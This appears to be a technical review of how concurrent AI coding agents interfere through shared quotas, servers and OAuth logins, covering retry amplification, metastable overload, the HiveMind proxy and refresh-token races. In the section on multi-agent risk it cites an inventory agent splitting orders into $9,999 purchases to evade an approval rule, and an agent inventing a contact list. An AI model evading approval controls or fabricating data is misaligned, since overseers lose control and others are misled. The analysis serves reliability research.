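# Resource contention and failure coupling among concurrent AI agents

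## What concurrent agents share and how one can affect another

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. Software gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model chooses, such as editing a file or running a program, and feeds the results back until the model produces a final answer. Companies and individual developers often run many agents at once, and these agents usually share at least one of the following: an account with a model provider, a set of login credentials, the computers that run the model, or the machine that runs the agents' own programs. A fleet is a set of agents that run at the same time and share at least one resource. Resource contention occurs when the agents in a fleet together demand more of a resource than is available at that moment. One agent may then fail, slow down or act differently because of the work another is doing, an effect called failure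 coupling. It can happen even when the agents exchange no messages and neither is faulty.

Operating system designers faced a similar problem when several programs first had to share one processor and one memory, and several recent research systems for agent fleets openly borrow their solutions. The analogy is imperfect, because of how the agent loop works.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, handles a user's request. Codex combines the request with standing instructions and a list of the available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model receives the prompt as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one, and generates new tokens in return. These spell out either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which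 is a request to run a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The text a model receives on a call is its context, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that one call can use. Because each call repeats everything that came before, the total number of tokens an agent sends grows with the square of the number of calls. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the fortieth call carries 40,000 and all forty calls carry 820,000. Providers can store the work already done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which greatly cuts the cost of running the model, and Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Even so, a call late in a task is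 usually far larger than one near the start.

### What a fleet shares

Suppose a software team runs ten coding agents on one account and one office server. Each agent has its own task and its own copy of the code, and none sends messages to another. The agents can still affect one another through several shared resources, including the account and the server.

Each model call carries a key, a secret string that identifies the account. The provider counts requests and tokens against a quota, the amount an account may use in a given time, so ten agents with one key share one quota. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that queues the model calls of several agents. By default, the program assumes that an Anthropic account may make 50 requests and use 80,000 tokens a minute, though actual quotas differ from account to account. With these defaults, if the quota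 counts every input token, an agent with a 20,000-token context that makes three calls a minute needs 60,000 tokens, which is within the quota, but two such agents need 120,000 and exceed it. Ten need 600,000 tokens, although their 30 requests a minute are well under the request limit.

Calls made through the account go to the model server, the machines on which the provider (or the team, if it hosts its own model) runs the model. The server processes calls from many agents together and has limited memory for them, so one agent's long call can delay another's short one.

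The tools run in a separate place, often on the team's own machine and inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a command may change and whether it may reach the network. Codex applies its sandbox only to the command-line tool it supplies; tools that users add from outside have to enforce their own limits. Many teams also run each agent's commands in a container, which separates its files and processes from those of other agents and so keeps agents from overwriting each other's work. Containers on the same server still share its memory, processor and disk.

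### Measuring one agent's effect on another

Whether agent A has harmed agent B in this way is a matter of comparison. Run B on its task alone. Then run it on the same task, with the same model, instructions and quota, while A works beside it, and keep A from sending B anything or touching B's files. Any difference in B's results is the coupling. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a single pair of runs proves little, and the useful quantity is a difference between rates over many runs:

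$$\Delta_B = P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A running}) - P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{B alone})$$

The same subtraction works for completion time, the quality of B's output, or how often B takes some risky action. Tasks that are too hard for B don't affect the difference, because B fails them in both conditions.

*ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this one. It started with 89 command-line tasks from a public benchmark, dropped 14 that the model could not finish within the time limit, and ran the remaining 75 at once on a single machine with 4 gigabytes of memory. Eleven failed. Reserving each task's peak demand in advance let all 75 succeed, but the batch took about twice as long (6,837 seconds against 3,392). All 75 also succeeded, in 3,254 seconds, under the paper's own scheduler, which holds a command back until there is room for it. Task difficulty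 therefore can't explain the eleven failures.

The 15 percent failure rate came from running seventy-five tasks on only 4 gigabytes of memory, so it isn't a good estimate of how often the team with ten agents would see such failures. The average memory use in that run is more relevant to the team: it was only about 15 percent, excluding failed tasks. Contention comes from peaks that coincide, so a machine can run out of memory even when its average use is low.

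The closest real counterpart to the fleet of ten is an April 2026 incident described by Agyemang and colleagues. They started eleven Claude Code agents (Anthropic's coding agent) on one key, and three failed, two from reset connections and one from a 502 server error. Each had used about 45,000 tokens by then. They conclude that starting the agents five seconds apart would have kept all eleven running. That may well be right, but they don't report rerunning the agents that way, and neither kind of error shows which resource ran short. The agents also shared a network proxy, a program that relays their traffic, and a brief fault at the provider could have produced the same errors.

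Their tests on a simulated server are cleaner. With a limit of 50 requests a minute and no random faults, five simulated agents running together all finished, but ten running together all failed. The simulated agents stop at the first error they can't recover from, so failures probably rise more steeply with the number of agents than they would in a fleet whose software retries.

### From load to harm

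Between one agent's work and another agent's trouble lies a chain of causes:

load → shortage → signal → the agent's response → effect on the task → effect on safety

In the fleet of ten, suppose agent A starts on a large module and sends long prompts in quick succession. This load uses up the account's tokens for the minute, and the shortage makes agent B's next call fail, often with the HTTP status code 429, "too many requests". B's software may wait and retry the call, or it may pass the error text to the model, which then selects B's next step. Depending on that response, B finishes late, gives up, or skips the step that needed the call. The shortage becomes a safety problem if the skipped step was running the tests, or if a second model that reviews B's actions uses the same exhausted account. A harmful change is then more likely to get through if the system lets unreviewed actions proceed.

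The sequence can stop at any step. For example, the queueing program that Agyemang and colleagues built retries failed calls itself, so the agent gets a slow answer instead of an error.

*AgentRM* (Jianshu She, 2026) reviews bug reports posted on GitHub for six agent frameworks. In OpenClaw, an open-source framework, a periodic check-in got stuck in a loop and sent so many calls that it triggered rate limits for every agent in the system. In another report, a test run used 6.3 gigabytes of memory and crashed the gateway, the process through which all the agents' sessions ran, and every active session lost its state. In a third, background tasks filled all the slots for running work, which delayed a user's urgent message by more than six hours. The review gives no rate for such events, and people probably report the dramatic ones more readily.

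Signals vary in how much they reveal. A reply may arrive late or stop halfway. Zou and colleagues point out that, to an agent, a command waiting in a queue looks the same as one running slowly. There may be no signal at all, as when a service substitutes a weaker model without notice. Even a plain error can be misleading about the cause, because the container that runs out of memory may not be the one that used too much.

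### How agents differ from ordinary clients

Programs have competed for quotas and servers since web services began. An ordinary client, such as a program that fetches weather data every ten minutes, loses little when a request fails, because it retries later and the new request does not depend on the old one.

An agent's calls depend on each other because each prompt contains the results of earlier steps, so the agent can't skip a failed call and carry on. Agyemang and colleagues put a typical session at 50,000 to 500,000 tokens over dozens of calls, and write that an agent usually cannot recover from a failure in the middle, because a restart loses the context after the agent has already changed files. This seems too strong as a general rule. Codex sends the full conversation with every call, as Bolin explains, so its software can in principle resend a rejected call unchanged. The state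 is at risk when the process holding it crashes, as in the OpenClaw case, because the half-edited files remain but the record of what the agent meant to do with them may be lost.

Demand is also hard to forecast. The model's output at each step determines whether there is another call and which command runs, and some coding agents start further agents to work in parallel. In the tasks that Zou and colleagues observed, the need for memory, processor time and disk access could vary tenfold or more between stages. Compiling a program may use most of the machine's capacity, whereas moving a file uses almost none.

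Agents also handle errors differently from ordinary clients. An ordinary client follows a fixed rule, such as waiting two seconds between attempts and giving up after five. The software around an agent may contain a similar rule, but an error that gets past it becomes text in the model's context, and the model generates its next action from that text. It may try another command, "repair" code that was never broken, or repeat the failing command many times, which adds to the load. Zou and colleagues warn of such repetition, though they infer it from how agents work and did not measure it. They also note that people on a shared server usually notice one another and agree on how to share it, whereas an agent in a container has, by default, no information that other agents exist.

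Agents tolerate delay better than most clients. A model's output depends on its input and hardly at all on how much time has passed, so a scheduler can hold a command back for a minute without changing what the agent does next. Timeouts limit how long it can wait. Codex's command-line tool accepts a maximum time for each command, and if the time limit starts counting while the command is still in the queue, a long enough wait will make the command fail.

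### Coupling through resources and errors spread by messages

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, argues that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe, because some failures arise only when agents interact. The paper lists six failure modes. Five concern what agents communicate or believe: errors that pass from agent to agent, misread messages, blind spots common to agents built on the same model, agreement with a peer's mistake, and wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do. The sixth, mixed motive dynamics, in which agents with different goals work against each other, is the only one that explicitly includes competition for limited resources. The example given is of strategic behaviour, in which an inventory agent splits its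 orders into purchases of $9,999 to get around an approval rule that a cash-flow agent has imposed.

Resource coupling supports the institute's general claim in a simpler way. All ten coding agents may pass their tests and have compatible goals, but the fleet can still fail if the testers ran them one at a time.

Coupling through shared resources differs from what the 2025 report calls a cascading reliability failure, in which a false statement passes from one agent to others. In the report's example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", and the purchasing, production and shipping agents all act on the wrong number. Two changes to the set-up would distinguish the cases. Giving every agent its own quota and machine would remove the coupling through resources, but the false number would do as much damage as before. Replacing the forecasting agent's messages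 with meaningless text of the same length, sent at the same times, would remove the false number but keep any effect of load. Blind spots that agents share because they use the same model would remain after both changes, and an agent with such a blind spot fails on the same input even when it runs alone.

The absence of a message between agents does not show that a failure came from resource contention. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in a shared digital environment. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list. The shared file carried the false belief between them without any message, but the error was in the content, so a larger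 quota or more disk space would not have helped. Real incidents can combine content errors with resource shortages. An agent that runs out of memory while writing a file leaves a fragment, which the next agent may read as complete.

The 2026 report also adds "shared resource management failure" to the earlier list of failure modes. For example, a team of agents shares a pool of credits for model calls that refills once a day. The agents use it up long before the reset, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little. Reid and colleagues explain this as a tragedy of the commons, in which no single agent has an incentive to conserve. That explanation fits some cases, but not the looping check-in in OpenClaw, which exhausted a shared allowance without advancing any agent's task.

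The institute consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations often have several agents but rarely build systems in which the agents deliberately communicate. The agents may come across each other's work in documents, calendars and code. Otherwise, their main link may be a shared account or server, which a diagram of message paths would omit.

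## Shared quotas, rejected calls and retries

The ten coding agents on one account send separate model calls, but the provider counts them against a shared quota and rejects any that exceed it. Providers differ in what they count and over how long, so the same work by one agent can greatly reduce how much the others can do under one provider's rules and barely affect them under another's.

### What counts against a quota

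Giving each agent its own key rarely separates them, because providers usually apply limits to a larger unit. Google limits use of its Gemini models by project, and a project can hold many keys. OpenAI sets limits for an organisation and for the projects within it, and Mistral sets them for each workspace, a similar subdivision, according to its *Usage limits*. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits for the whole organisation, and a customer can add lower ones for each workspace. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, gives each subscription a quota for each model in each region. The customer divides that quota among deployments, which are separately addressed instances of a model. A single OpenAI key can have its own limit, but that limit applies to monthly spending, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*.

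Moving some agents to another model doesn't always help. Anthropic counts calls to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 against one combined limit, and OpenAI also has groups of models that share a limit.

Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens separately. Its default input limits exclude cached tokens, which are parts of a prompt stored from an earlier call. On the lowest standard tier, an organisation may send Claude Fable 5.2 4,000 requests and 500,000 uncached input tokens a minute. This is far more than the 50 requests and 80,000 tokens that HiveMind assumes, although new accounts may start lower. The ten agents described earlier send 600,000 tokens a minute, which would exceed the limit if none were cached. If 80 percent were cached, only 120,000 would count, about a quarter of the limit. A fleet that depends on caching can therefore exceed its quota without making more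 calls if its cached text expires.

OpenAI and Microsoft count a call against the quota using an estimate that depends on the maximum output the caller allows. An agent that allows 4,000 tokens for answers of about 200 therefore uses up quota it never needs, leaving less for the other agents. Anthropic counts only the output the model produces.

### Token buckets and short windows

Anthropic enforces its limits with a token bucket, a common algorithm whose "tokens" are permits and not pieces of text. The bucket holds at most $B$ permits and gains $r$ of them each second, and once it is full any further permits are lost. Each request takes one permit, and the server rejects a request that arrives when the bucket is empty. (A limit on text tokens works in the same way, except that a long prompt takes more permits than a short one.) In any period of $t$ seconds, the number of accepted requests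 is therefore at most

$$N(t) \le B + rt$$

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls $B$ the burst rate and $r$ the sustained rate. According to AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, the bucket for one group of read-only requests holds 100 permits, so a customer can send 100 of these requests in one second, and any further ones in that second fail.

The burst allowance can be very small. Anthropic and OpenAI both note that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, and Microsoft typically checks the request rate over 1 or 10 seconds. If the ten agents all make their first call at the same moment under a limit of one request a second, nine of those calls may fail, even though ten calls are only a sixth of the minute's allowance.

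Some providers also limit how fast usage may grow. Anthropic takes the organisation's highest recent usage per minute, adds an amount that depends on the model, and may reject calls above that level even when the account is well within its quota. OpenAI advises customers who already send a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. A team that starts all its agents at nine each morning may therefore get rejections that the same agents would not get at noon, once usage has built up.

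All of these rejections carry the status code 429, but so do some that retrying can't fix. An organisation on Anthropic's Start tier that has spent $500 in a month gets a 429 for every call until the next month begins, unless it arranges a higher limit. One agent stuck in a loop could use up that limit and stop the other nine for weeks. These 429s lack the retry-after header, which gives the number of seconds to wait, and usually carry a distinguishing error code. Software that checks only the status code will still keep retrying.

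The load behind a rejection may come from another company. Microsoft's pay-as-you-go customers share a pool of capacity, and when demand approaches the pool's limits, Microsoft may lower a customer's effective quota, typically for a few hours. Many customers mistake such shortages for a problem with their own quota and ask for a larger one, which doesn't help. Their usage charts can add to the confusion because they only show tokens from successful calls.

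### Why rejected agents retry together

Suppose the provider accepts one request a second and the ten agents call at the same instant. One call succeeds. The other nine agents run the same software, which waits one second before the first retry, two before the second and four before the third. They therefore retry at the same instant each time, and only one call succeeds in each round. After three retries, the agents have sent 34 calls, of which four succeeded, and six agents have given up. The provider could have accepted eight calls in those seven seconds.

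The waits in this example double each time, which is called exponential backoff, but the agents still retry together because they all started waiting at the same moment and follow the same rule. Adding a random amount to each agent's wait, called jitter, spreads the calls out so that more of them arrive when a permit is available. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* also recommends jitter for scheduled jobs, because programs that run once a minute tend to cluster in the first few seconds of the minute. A retry-after header can make agents retry together again, since those rejected in the same second may all receive the same wait time. OpenAI therefore tells customers to treat that time as a minimum and add a small random delay.

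Backoff and jitter change when calls arrive, but they reduce the number of calls only under some conditions, which *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) describes. A client that makes one request at a time sends fewer in total when it backs off, because it cannot send its next request while it waits. Backoff doesn't help in a long overload of a website with a million independent visitors, because each new visitor arrives without knowing that the site has already rejected others.

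A single agent makes one call at a time, because it needs each reply before it can make the next call. If ten agents would each make seven calls a minute but the account allows 50 in total, agents that wait can make five calls a minute each. Their tasks may take up to 40 percent longer, but none has to fail. This protection disappears when new agents start regardless of how the existing ones are doing, for example when a company starts one for each customer message. It also weakens when agents start other agents.

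### How retries multiply

Take the harder case, in which requests arrive at a steady rate whatever happens to earlier ones. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt fails and $k$ the number of retries the software allows. Every request leads to a first attempt. It leads to a second with probability $p$, to a third with probability $p^2$, and so on up to $p^k$. The expected number of attempts per request, which is the retry amplification, is

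$$A = 1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^k = \frac{1 - p^{k+1}}{1 - p}$$

and the request fails for good with probability $p^{k+1}$. The formula assumes that one rejection doesn't make the next more likely, which is closer to the truth with jitter than without.

Retries handle rare, random faults with little extra load. With $p = 0.01$ and three retries, the software sends about 1 percent more calls, and only one request in 100 million fails. In an overload, however, $p$ depends on how many attempts the fleet sends.

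In an illustrative case, an account allows 50 requests a minute, the agents want to make 70, and the software retries a rejected request up to three times. If rejected calls don't count against the limit, the provider still accepts 50 requests a minute, so 20 of every 70 must eventually fail. A request fails only when all four attempts are rejected, so if each attempt is rejected with probability $p$, then $p^4 = 2/7$ and $p \approx 0.73$. The agents make about 2.7 attempts per request, or about 186 a minute. About 29 percent of requests still fail, the same share as without retries. The retries change only which requests succeed and how long they take.

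Rejections usually do cost something. OpenAI and Microsoft both count failed requests towards the per-minute limit, though neither gives the exact weight. On a server, turning a call away takes a little processing, and a call that times out halfway may have used much of the work of a complete one. Let $c$ be the cost of a failed attempt as a fraction of a successful one, $D$ the demand and $C$ the capacity. When the capacity is fully used and the rates have settled,

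$$D \cdot A \cdot \big[(1 - p) + c\,p\big] = C$$

With $c = 0.1$, the solution is $p \approx 0.87$. The fleet sends about 230 attempts a minute, and only about 30 requests succeed, compared with about 48 without retries. The 200 or so rejected attempts use as much quota as 20 successful calls.

Amplification gets worse when several layers of software each retry. In Microsoft's example, a retry library makes up to six attempts and the client software beneath it makes up to three for each, for a total of up to 18. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a request that passes through five layers, each trying three times, so a failing database at the bottom receives 243 attempts. An agent adds another layer if its model repeats a failed step.

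### Overload that outlasts its cause

Suppose the surge ends and demand falls from 70 requests a minute to 40, comfortably below the capacity of 50. With expensive failures, say $c = 0.5$, the fleet may still not recover. The work it sends is now

$$40\,(1 + p + p^2 + p^3)\,(1 - 0.5p)$$

which is less than 50 if $p$ is below about 0.35 and more than 50 if $p$ is above it. If the surge leaves $p$ at 0.2, the work comes to 45 and the rejections die away. If it leaves $p$ at 0.5, the work comes to 56, so the server rejects more attempts, which leads to more retries and a still higher $p$, until almost nothing succeeds. The same 40 requests a minute can therefore lead to two quite different outcomes, depending on how bad things were when the surge ended.

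An overload that sustains itself in this way is a metastable failure. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues proposed a framework with three states in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). A system in the stable state recovers by itself from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state it handles its normal load, but a trigger such as a surge can push it into the metastable failure state, where a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues treat the loop as the root cause, because many triggers can start the same loop and fixing one trigger leaves the others.

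Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, added a boundary between the stable and vulnerable states. If feedback can multiply the work by at most a factor $w$, a system is safe from metastable failure as long as its normal load stays below

$$C_{\text{stable}} = \frac{C}{w}$$

(Their full version has a second factor for feedback that reduces capacity.) In the example, a request can lead to at most four failed attempts, each taking half the work of a successful call, so $w = 2$ and the boundary is 25 requests a minute. At 40 requests a minute, the account is vulnerable even though it looks lightly loaded. If the software allowed only one retry, the work at that demand would never exceed 45 and the loop could not sustain itself. With no cap on retries, recovery is not guaranteed at any load.

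Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of these. They also described one more failure from inside Twitter. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, but one at IBM lasted more than three days. In over half of the cases, operators had to shed load, for example by dropping requests. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. By contrast, one database cluster running at 10 to 30 percent of its capacity recovered by itself from a large surge, which fits the framework's prediction for a stable system.

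The survey is good evidence that retry loops happen and are hard to stop, but it does not show how often they happen in fleets of agents. Companies publish reports mainly about severe outages, and some reports lack the detail needed to confirm a feedback loop. The incidents also date from 2021 or earlier, before anyone ran large numbers of coding agents.

Operators have an economic incentive to run in the vulnerable state. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90 percent of requests lets the operator serve 3,000 a second, until the cache fails and all 3,000 reach the database. Similarly, if a fleet has 80 percent of its input tokens cached, losing the cache multiplies its counted tokens by five. Brooker explains in *Metastability and Distributed Systems* that the usual error statistics can hide the danger. More retries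 lower the everyday error rate, so a team that watches only that rate may keep adding them and make a large failure more likely. Brooker recommends the 2021 paper but thinks it overstates its novelty, because control engineers and others already knew of such states.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that the earlier work describes symptoms rather than causes. They attribute metastable failures to a cycle in which each component's attempt to stabilise itself destabilises another, combined with a schedule that keeps favouring the harmful actions. They simulated a server that handles 35 requests per time step under a normal load of 30, with a client that resends unanswered requests every four steps. The system recovered from one surge. After another, the backlog kept growing even though the load had returned to 30, because the server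 was spending its time on retries of requests it had already served. Exponential backoff removed the failure. Serving first attempts before retries can also remove it, and they consider this the better remedy because it avoids the delay that backoff adds.

Backoff succeeds in the simulation even though, as Brooker warns, it only postpones work. Demand has fallen below capacity by the time the postponed retries arrive, so the server can handle them. If 70 requests a minute instead keep arriving for 50 places, a later retry meets the same shortage as an earlier one.

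### Limiting retries across a fleet

Even with a cap of three retries per call, the number of attempts can quadruple when every call fails. The client's own software can also use a token bucket to limit retries according to how many calls succeed. Each retry takes permits out of the bucket, and each successful call puts some back. The standard mode in AWS's *Retry behavior* includes such a bucket. In an example from Brooker (2022), each success adds a tenth of a permit, so during a long overload there is about one retry for every ten successes.

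With 70 requests and $c = 0.1$, this rule would give about 47 completions a minute, against 30 with three retries and 48 with none. It would also prevent the self-sustaining overload at 40 requests a minute. Once the initial permits are gone, a fleet whose calls all fail sends no retries, and 40 first attempts fit within the capacity of 50. AWS also offers an adaptive mode that can delay first attempts. This matters when first attempts alone exceed the limit, because limiting retries can't solve that problem.

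A circuit breaker is more drastic. It stops all calls once the error rate passes a threshold and, after a pause, lets a trial call through to test whether the service has recovered. The Amazon Builders' Library prefers the bucket, because a breaker makes a system switch abruptly between two modes, which is hard to test and can lengthen recovery. Brooker adds that each client has to estimate the error rate from its own calls. An agent that makes three calls a minute would estimate it very poorly.

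### HiveMind

A fleet can avoid the problem of poor local estimates by sending all its calls through one program. HiveMind, by Agyemang and colleagues, is a proxy of this kind. It runs on the user's machine, between the agents and the provider, and the agents' code needs no changes. The motive was the April 2026 incident in which 3 of 11 agents died. None of the three died of a 429, so it says little about quotas in particular. The proxy has five controls:

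- Admission control limits the number of calls in progress at once, to five by default for Anthropic, and makes the others wait.
- Rate-limit tracking reads the remaining quota from the provider's replies, keeps its own count of recent requests and tokens, and holds calls back when little is left.
- Backpressure lowers the limit on simultaneous calls when replies slow down or fail, and includes a circuit breaker.
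- Token budgets give each agent a ceiling. The agent gets a warning at 85 percent, and at 100 percent HiveMind saves its state and stops it.
- A priority queue puts important tasks first, then those with the lowest estimated token cost, and holds back any task that depends on an unfinished one.

Retrying failed calls is a separate mechanism, outside the list of five.

The backpressure control uses additive increase and multiplicative decrease, the method by which internet connections have long adjusted their sending rate. Let $n$ be the number of calls allowed at once. As long as the recent average latency stays within a target, each update raises the limit by a fixed step $a$, up to a maximum:

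$$n_{\text{new}} = \min(n + a,\; n_{\max})$$

If the average exceeds the target, or a call fails, HiveMind multiplies the limit by a fraction $b$ instead, down to a minimum:

$$n_{\text{new}} = \max(b\,n,\; n_{\min})$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are 0.5 by default. A single error cuts the limit from 5 to 2.5, and restoring it takes five good updates. Latency is a doubtful signal for language models because a long answer takes longer to generate even on an idle server. The default latency target for Anthropic is three seconds. If the measurement covers whole replies, one agent that writes long files could lower the limit for every agent.

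The circuit breaker creates a similar dependence. It opens when at least half of the calls in a window of 20 have failed, and then rejects every agent's calls for ten seconds. Ten failures from one agent could therefore block calls from the other nine agents.

HiveMind's waiting time before a retry is

$$d_k = \min\big(d_{\max},\; d_{\text{base}} \cdot 2^k + U(0, d_{\text{base}})\big)$$

where $k$ is here the number of the attempt and $U$ a random number between zero and $d_{\text{base}}$. The random part does not grow with the wait, and it disappears once the wait reaches its maximum. A retry-after value from the provider replaces the whole calculation, without the added delay that OpenAI recommends. HiveMind relies mainly on its admission limit to keep retries apart.

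Agyemang and colleagues tested the system on a mock server, a program that imitates a provider's replies, limits and faults.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Injected faults per call | Agents failed without HiveMind | Agents failed with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | none | 100% | 0% |
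| 11 (modelled on the incident) | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 (stress test) | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10 (with latency spikes) | 60 | none | 100% | 0% |

The simulated agents without HiveMind stop permanently at their first error, so every agent still working when the quota runs out fails on its next call. The failure rate can therefore jump from 0 to 100 percent as the number of agents rises from five to ten. Most real clients handle errors better. OpenAI's official client software retries rate-limit errors automatically, and the version that Microsoft recommends for Azure retries twice by default.

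A fair comparison would have tested the proxy against agents that retry on their own, using backoff and jitter. Agyemang and colleagues dismiss this option, arguing that ten agents rejected together would all retry at the same moment. That is true without jitter, but they did not test agents that use it. Their results show that retrying is much better than stopping at the first error, but not that a central proxy does better than ordinary client software.

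The failures that remain under HiveMind are also puzzling. The paper attributes those in the 11-agent and stress tests to injected faults that outlasted the permitted retries. That can't explain why a tenth of the agents failed in the 10-agent and 20-agent runs, which had no injected faults, or why none failed in the 50-agent run.

An ablation on the 11-agent scenario switched off parts of the system. The full system lost no agents. Removing admission control or rate-limit tracking made no difference, but one agent died without backpressure and seven died without retries (63.6 percent). With admission control alone, nine died (81.8 percent). In the main results for the same scenario, however, the full system lost two agents (18 percent). Since results for the same system differed by two agents, a difference of one agent is not meaningful. This applies to the effect of backpressure and to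 the finding that admission control alone did slightly worse than no HiveMind at all (nine deaths against eight).

The effect of retries is too large to dismiss in this way, but it may have little to do with contention. In the 11-agent scenario, the mock server made 13 percent of calls fail at random. An agent that made nine calls without retrying would hit at least one of these faults 71 percent of the time, even if it ran alone. The paper doesn't give the number of calls per agent, so we can't tell what share of the deaths came from sharing a quota. Running a single agent under the same faults would have separated the two causes.

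Agyemang and colleagues also tested HiveMind on real software, running ten agents, with three calls each, against two model servers on a local machine. In the reported runs, all ten agents finished on both servers, with or without HiveMind, because the servers queued waiting calls themselves. HiveMind added less than 3 milliseconds to a request, but the trials produced no contention for it to relieve. Tests with 20 to 50 agents on a commercial provider remain future work.

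Even a perfect proxy cannot raise the provider's limit. If 70 requests arrive each minute and the provider accepts 50, the proxy's queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new call has to wait about four minutes. The agent's timeout may expire before then. If its software then resends the call, retries pile up at the proxy instead of at the provider.

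## Shared credentials, lockouts and revocation

If the key or login shared by all ten coding agents expires, gets locked or otherwise becomes invalid, they all soon fail, even if the account has plenty of quota left. The failed calls usually return HTTP status code 401, for missing or invalid credentials, or 403, for valid credentials that don't permit the request. Waiting resolves most rejected calls, but not those rejected because the key was revoked.

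An API key, such as one sent with model calls, stays the same until it expires or someone revokes it, so many agents can use copies of it at once. A login through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without holding its password, needs regular renewal. The program receives a short-lived access token, which it sends with each call, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for the next access token. These tokens are secret strings, unrelated to the tokens in a prompt. Agents that share an OAuth login can interfere with each other when they renew it.

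### The refresh race

A thief with a copy of a refresh token could keep renewing access until the token stopped working. The IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, therefore requires a safeguard for programs that cannot keep a secret, such as command-line tools installed on users' machines. The authorisation server, which issues the tokens, must either bind each refresh token cryptographically to one installation of the program or use rotation, in which every renewal returns a new refresh token and invalidates the old one.

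Suppose agents A and B both hold refresh token R0 and the server uses rotation:

1. A sends R0 and receives a new access token and a new refresh token, R1.
2. B still has R0 in memory and sends it to renew its own access.
3. The server receives a token that it has already replaced. Someone may have stolen R0, and the server has no way to tell whether A or B is the thief.
4. The server refuses B and revokes R1.
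5. A's next renewal fails, and a person has to log in again.

The IETF accepts step 5 as a tradeoff for stopping a real theft. Its rule is designed for one legitimate client and one attacker, but two legitimate agents with copies of the same token produce the same pattern. If the server revokes only the refresh token, A can continue until its access token expires, so it may fail long after B's request despite having done nothing unusual.

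Servers respond differently when a refresh token is reused. An Oracle server can revoke all the refresh tokens it has issued. A developer's question on Shopify's forum, *Is the 1-hour refresh-token retry window a stable contract*, concerns a server that accepts an old token for an hour. The same two agents could therefore be logged out by the first server but keep working with the second.

### Reports from agent products

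Several Codex processes on one machine can share a login stored in a file. *Fix*, Chen's note on a March 2026 correction to the Codex code, describes how one process renewed the login and saved the new credential to the file while another kept the old one in memory. When the second process later tried to renew the login with the old credential, the attempt failed, but the process kept that credential and could retry indefinitely. Users had reported recurring error messages, mostly when several processes were running, and the messages stopped when they closed the extra processes.

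Chen reproduced the race with two processes, one login file and a mock server. Before the fix, the server received R0 twice. After the fix, it received R0 once, because the second process reloaded the file before renewing and found the new token. This is good evidence that the race existed in the software, but the test used a mock server, so it can't show that anyone lost a real login. The message users saw, "error sending request", also sounds more like a network fault than a refused token.

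*Fixed a hole in token refresh logic for app server*, a change from the month before, comes closer to showing real refusals. An earlier change had made Codex check the file after a 401, but users still reported a message that their refresh token "was already used" and that they had to sign in again.

Checking the file helps only processes that read the same file. If a team copies it to ten machines, a renewal on one leaves the other nine with outdated copies. OpenAI's *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)* therefore says never to share the file between concurrent jobs or machines. Codex renews a login once it is about eight days old, so ten copies made on the same day would also need renewal at about the same time.

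Claude Code has had similar problems. In March 2026, Anthropic fixed a fault that made concurrent sessions log in repeatedly whenever any session renewed its token. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude* lists a later fix, in version 2.1.136, for refresh tokens that disappeared when logins to several outside tool servers renewed at once. Yet Aident's *Claude Code MCP Unauthorized?* summarises a user's report that matches the full sequence above in versions 2.1.222 and 2.1.226. In that report, several processes started within seconds of each other, one renewal succeeded, another failed, and every session then needed a new login.

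Another user's report, reposted as *OAuth token refresh race condition kills parent session during parallel agent spawns*, says that starting three or four agents in parallel sometimes logged out the session that had started them. The suggested workaround was to run at most three agents and start them 30 seconds apart. In *OAuth MCPs still require daily re-auth on 3.3.30*, a user of the code editor Cursor similarly reports that with about four windows open, at least one login to a tool server lapsed within a day.

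These sources are bug reports and release notes, several of them second-hand. They show that refresh races happen in widely used agent products and can return after a fix, but not how often they happen per session or per fleet.

### Lockout, suspension and revocation

Many services lock an account after a set number of failed logins. Suppose the limit is ten and someone changes the password without updating ten of the agents that share the account. If each agent's software allows three attempts, those agents can make 30 in total, and the account locks after the tenth. An eleventh agent that already has the new password then can't log in either. Even limiting each agent to one attempt doesn't solve this, because ten failures still lock the account. The agents need a shared count of failures, or a rule that the first refusal stops all further attempts.

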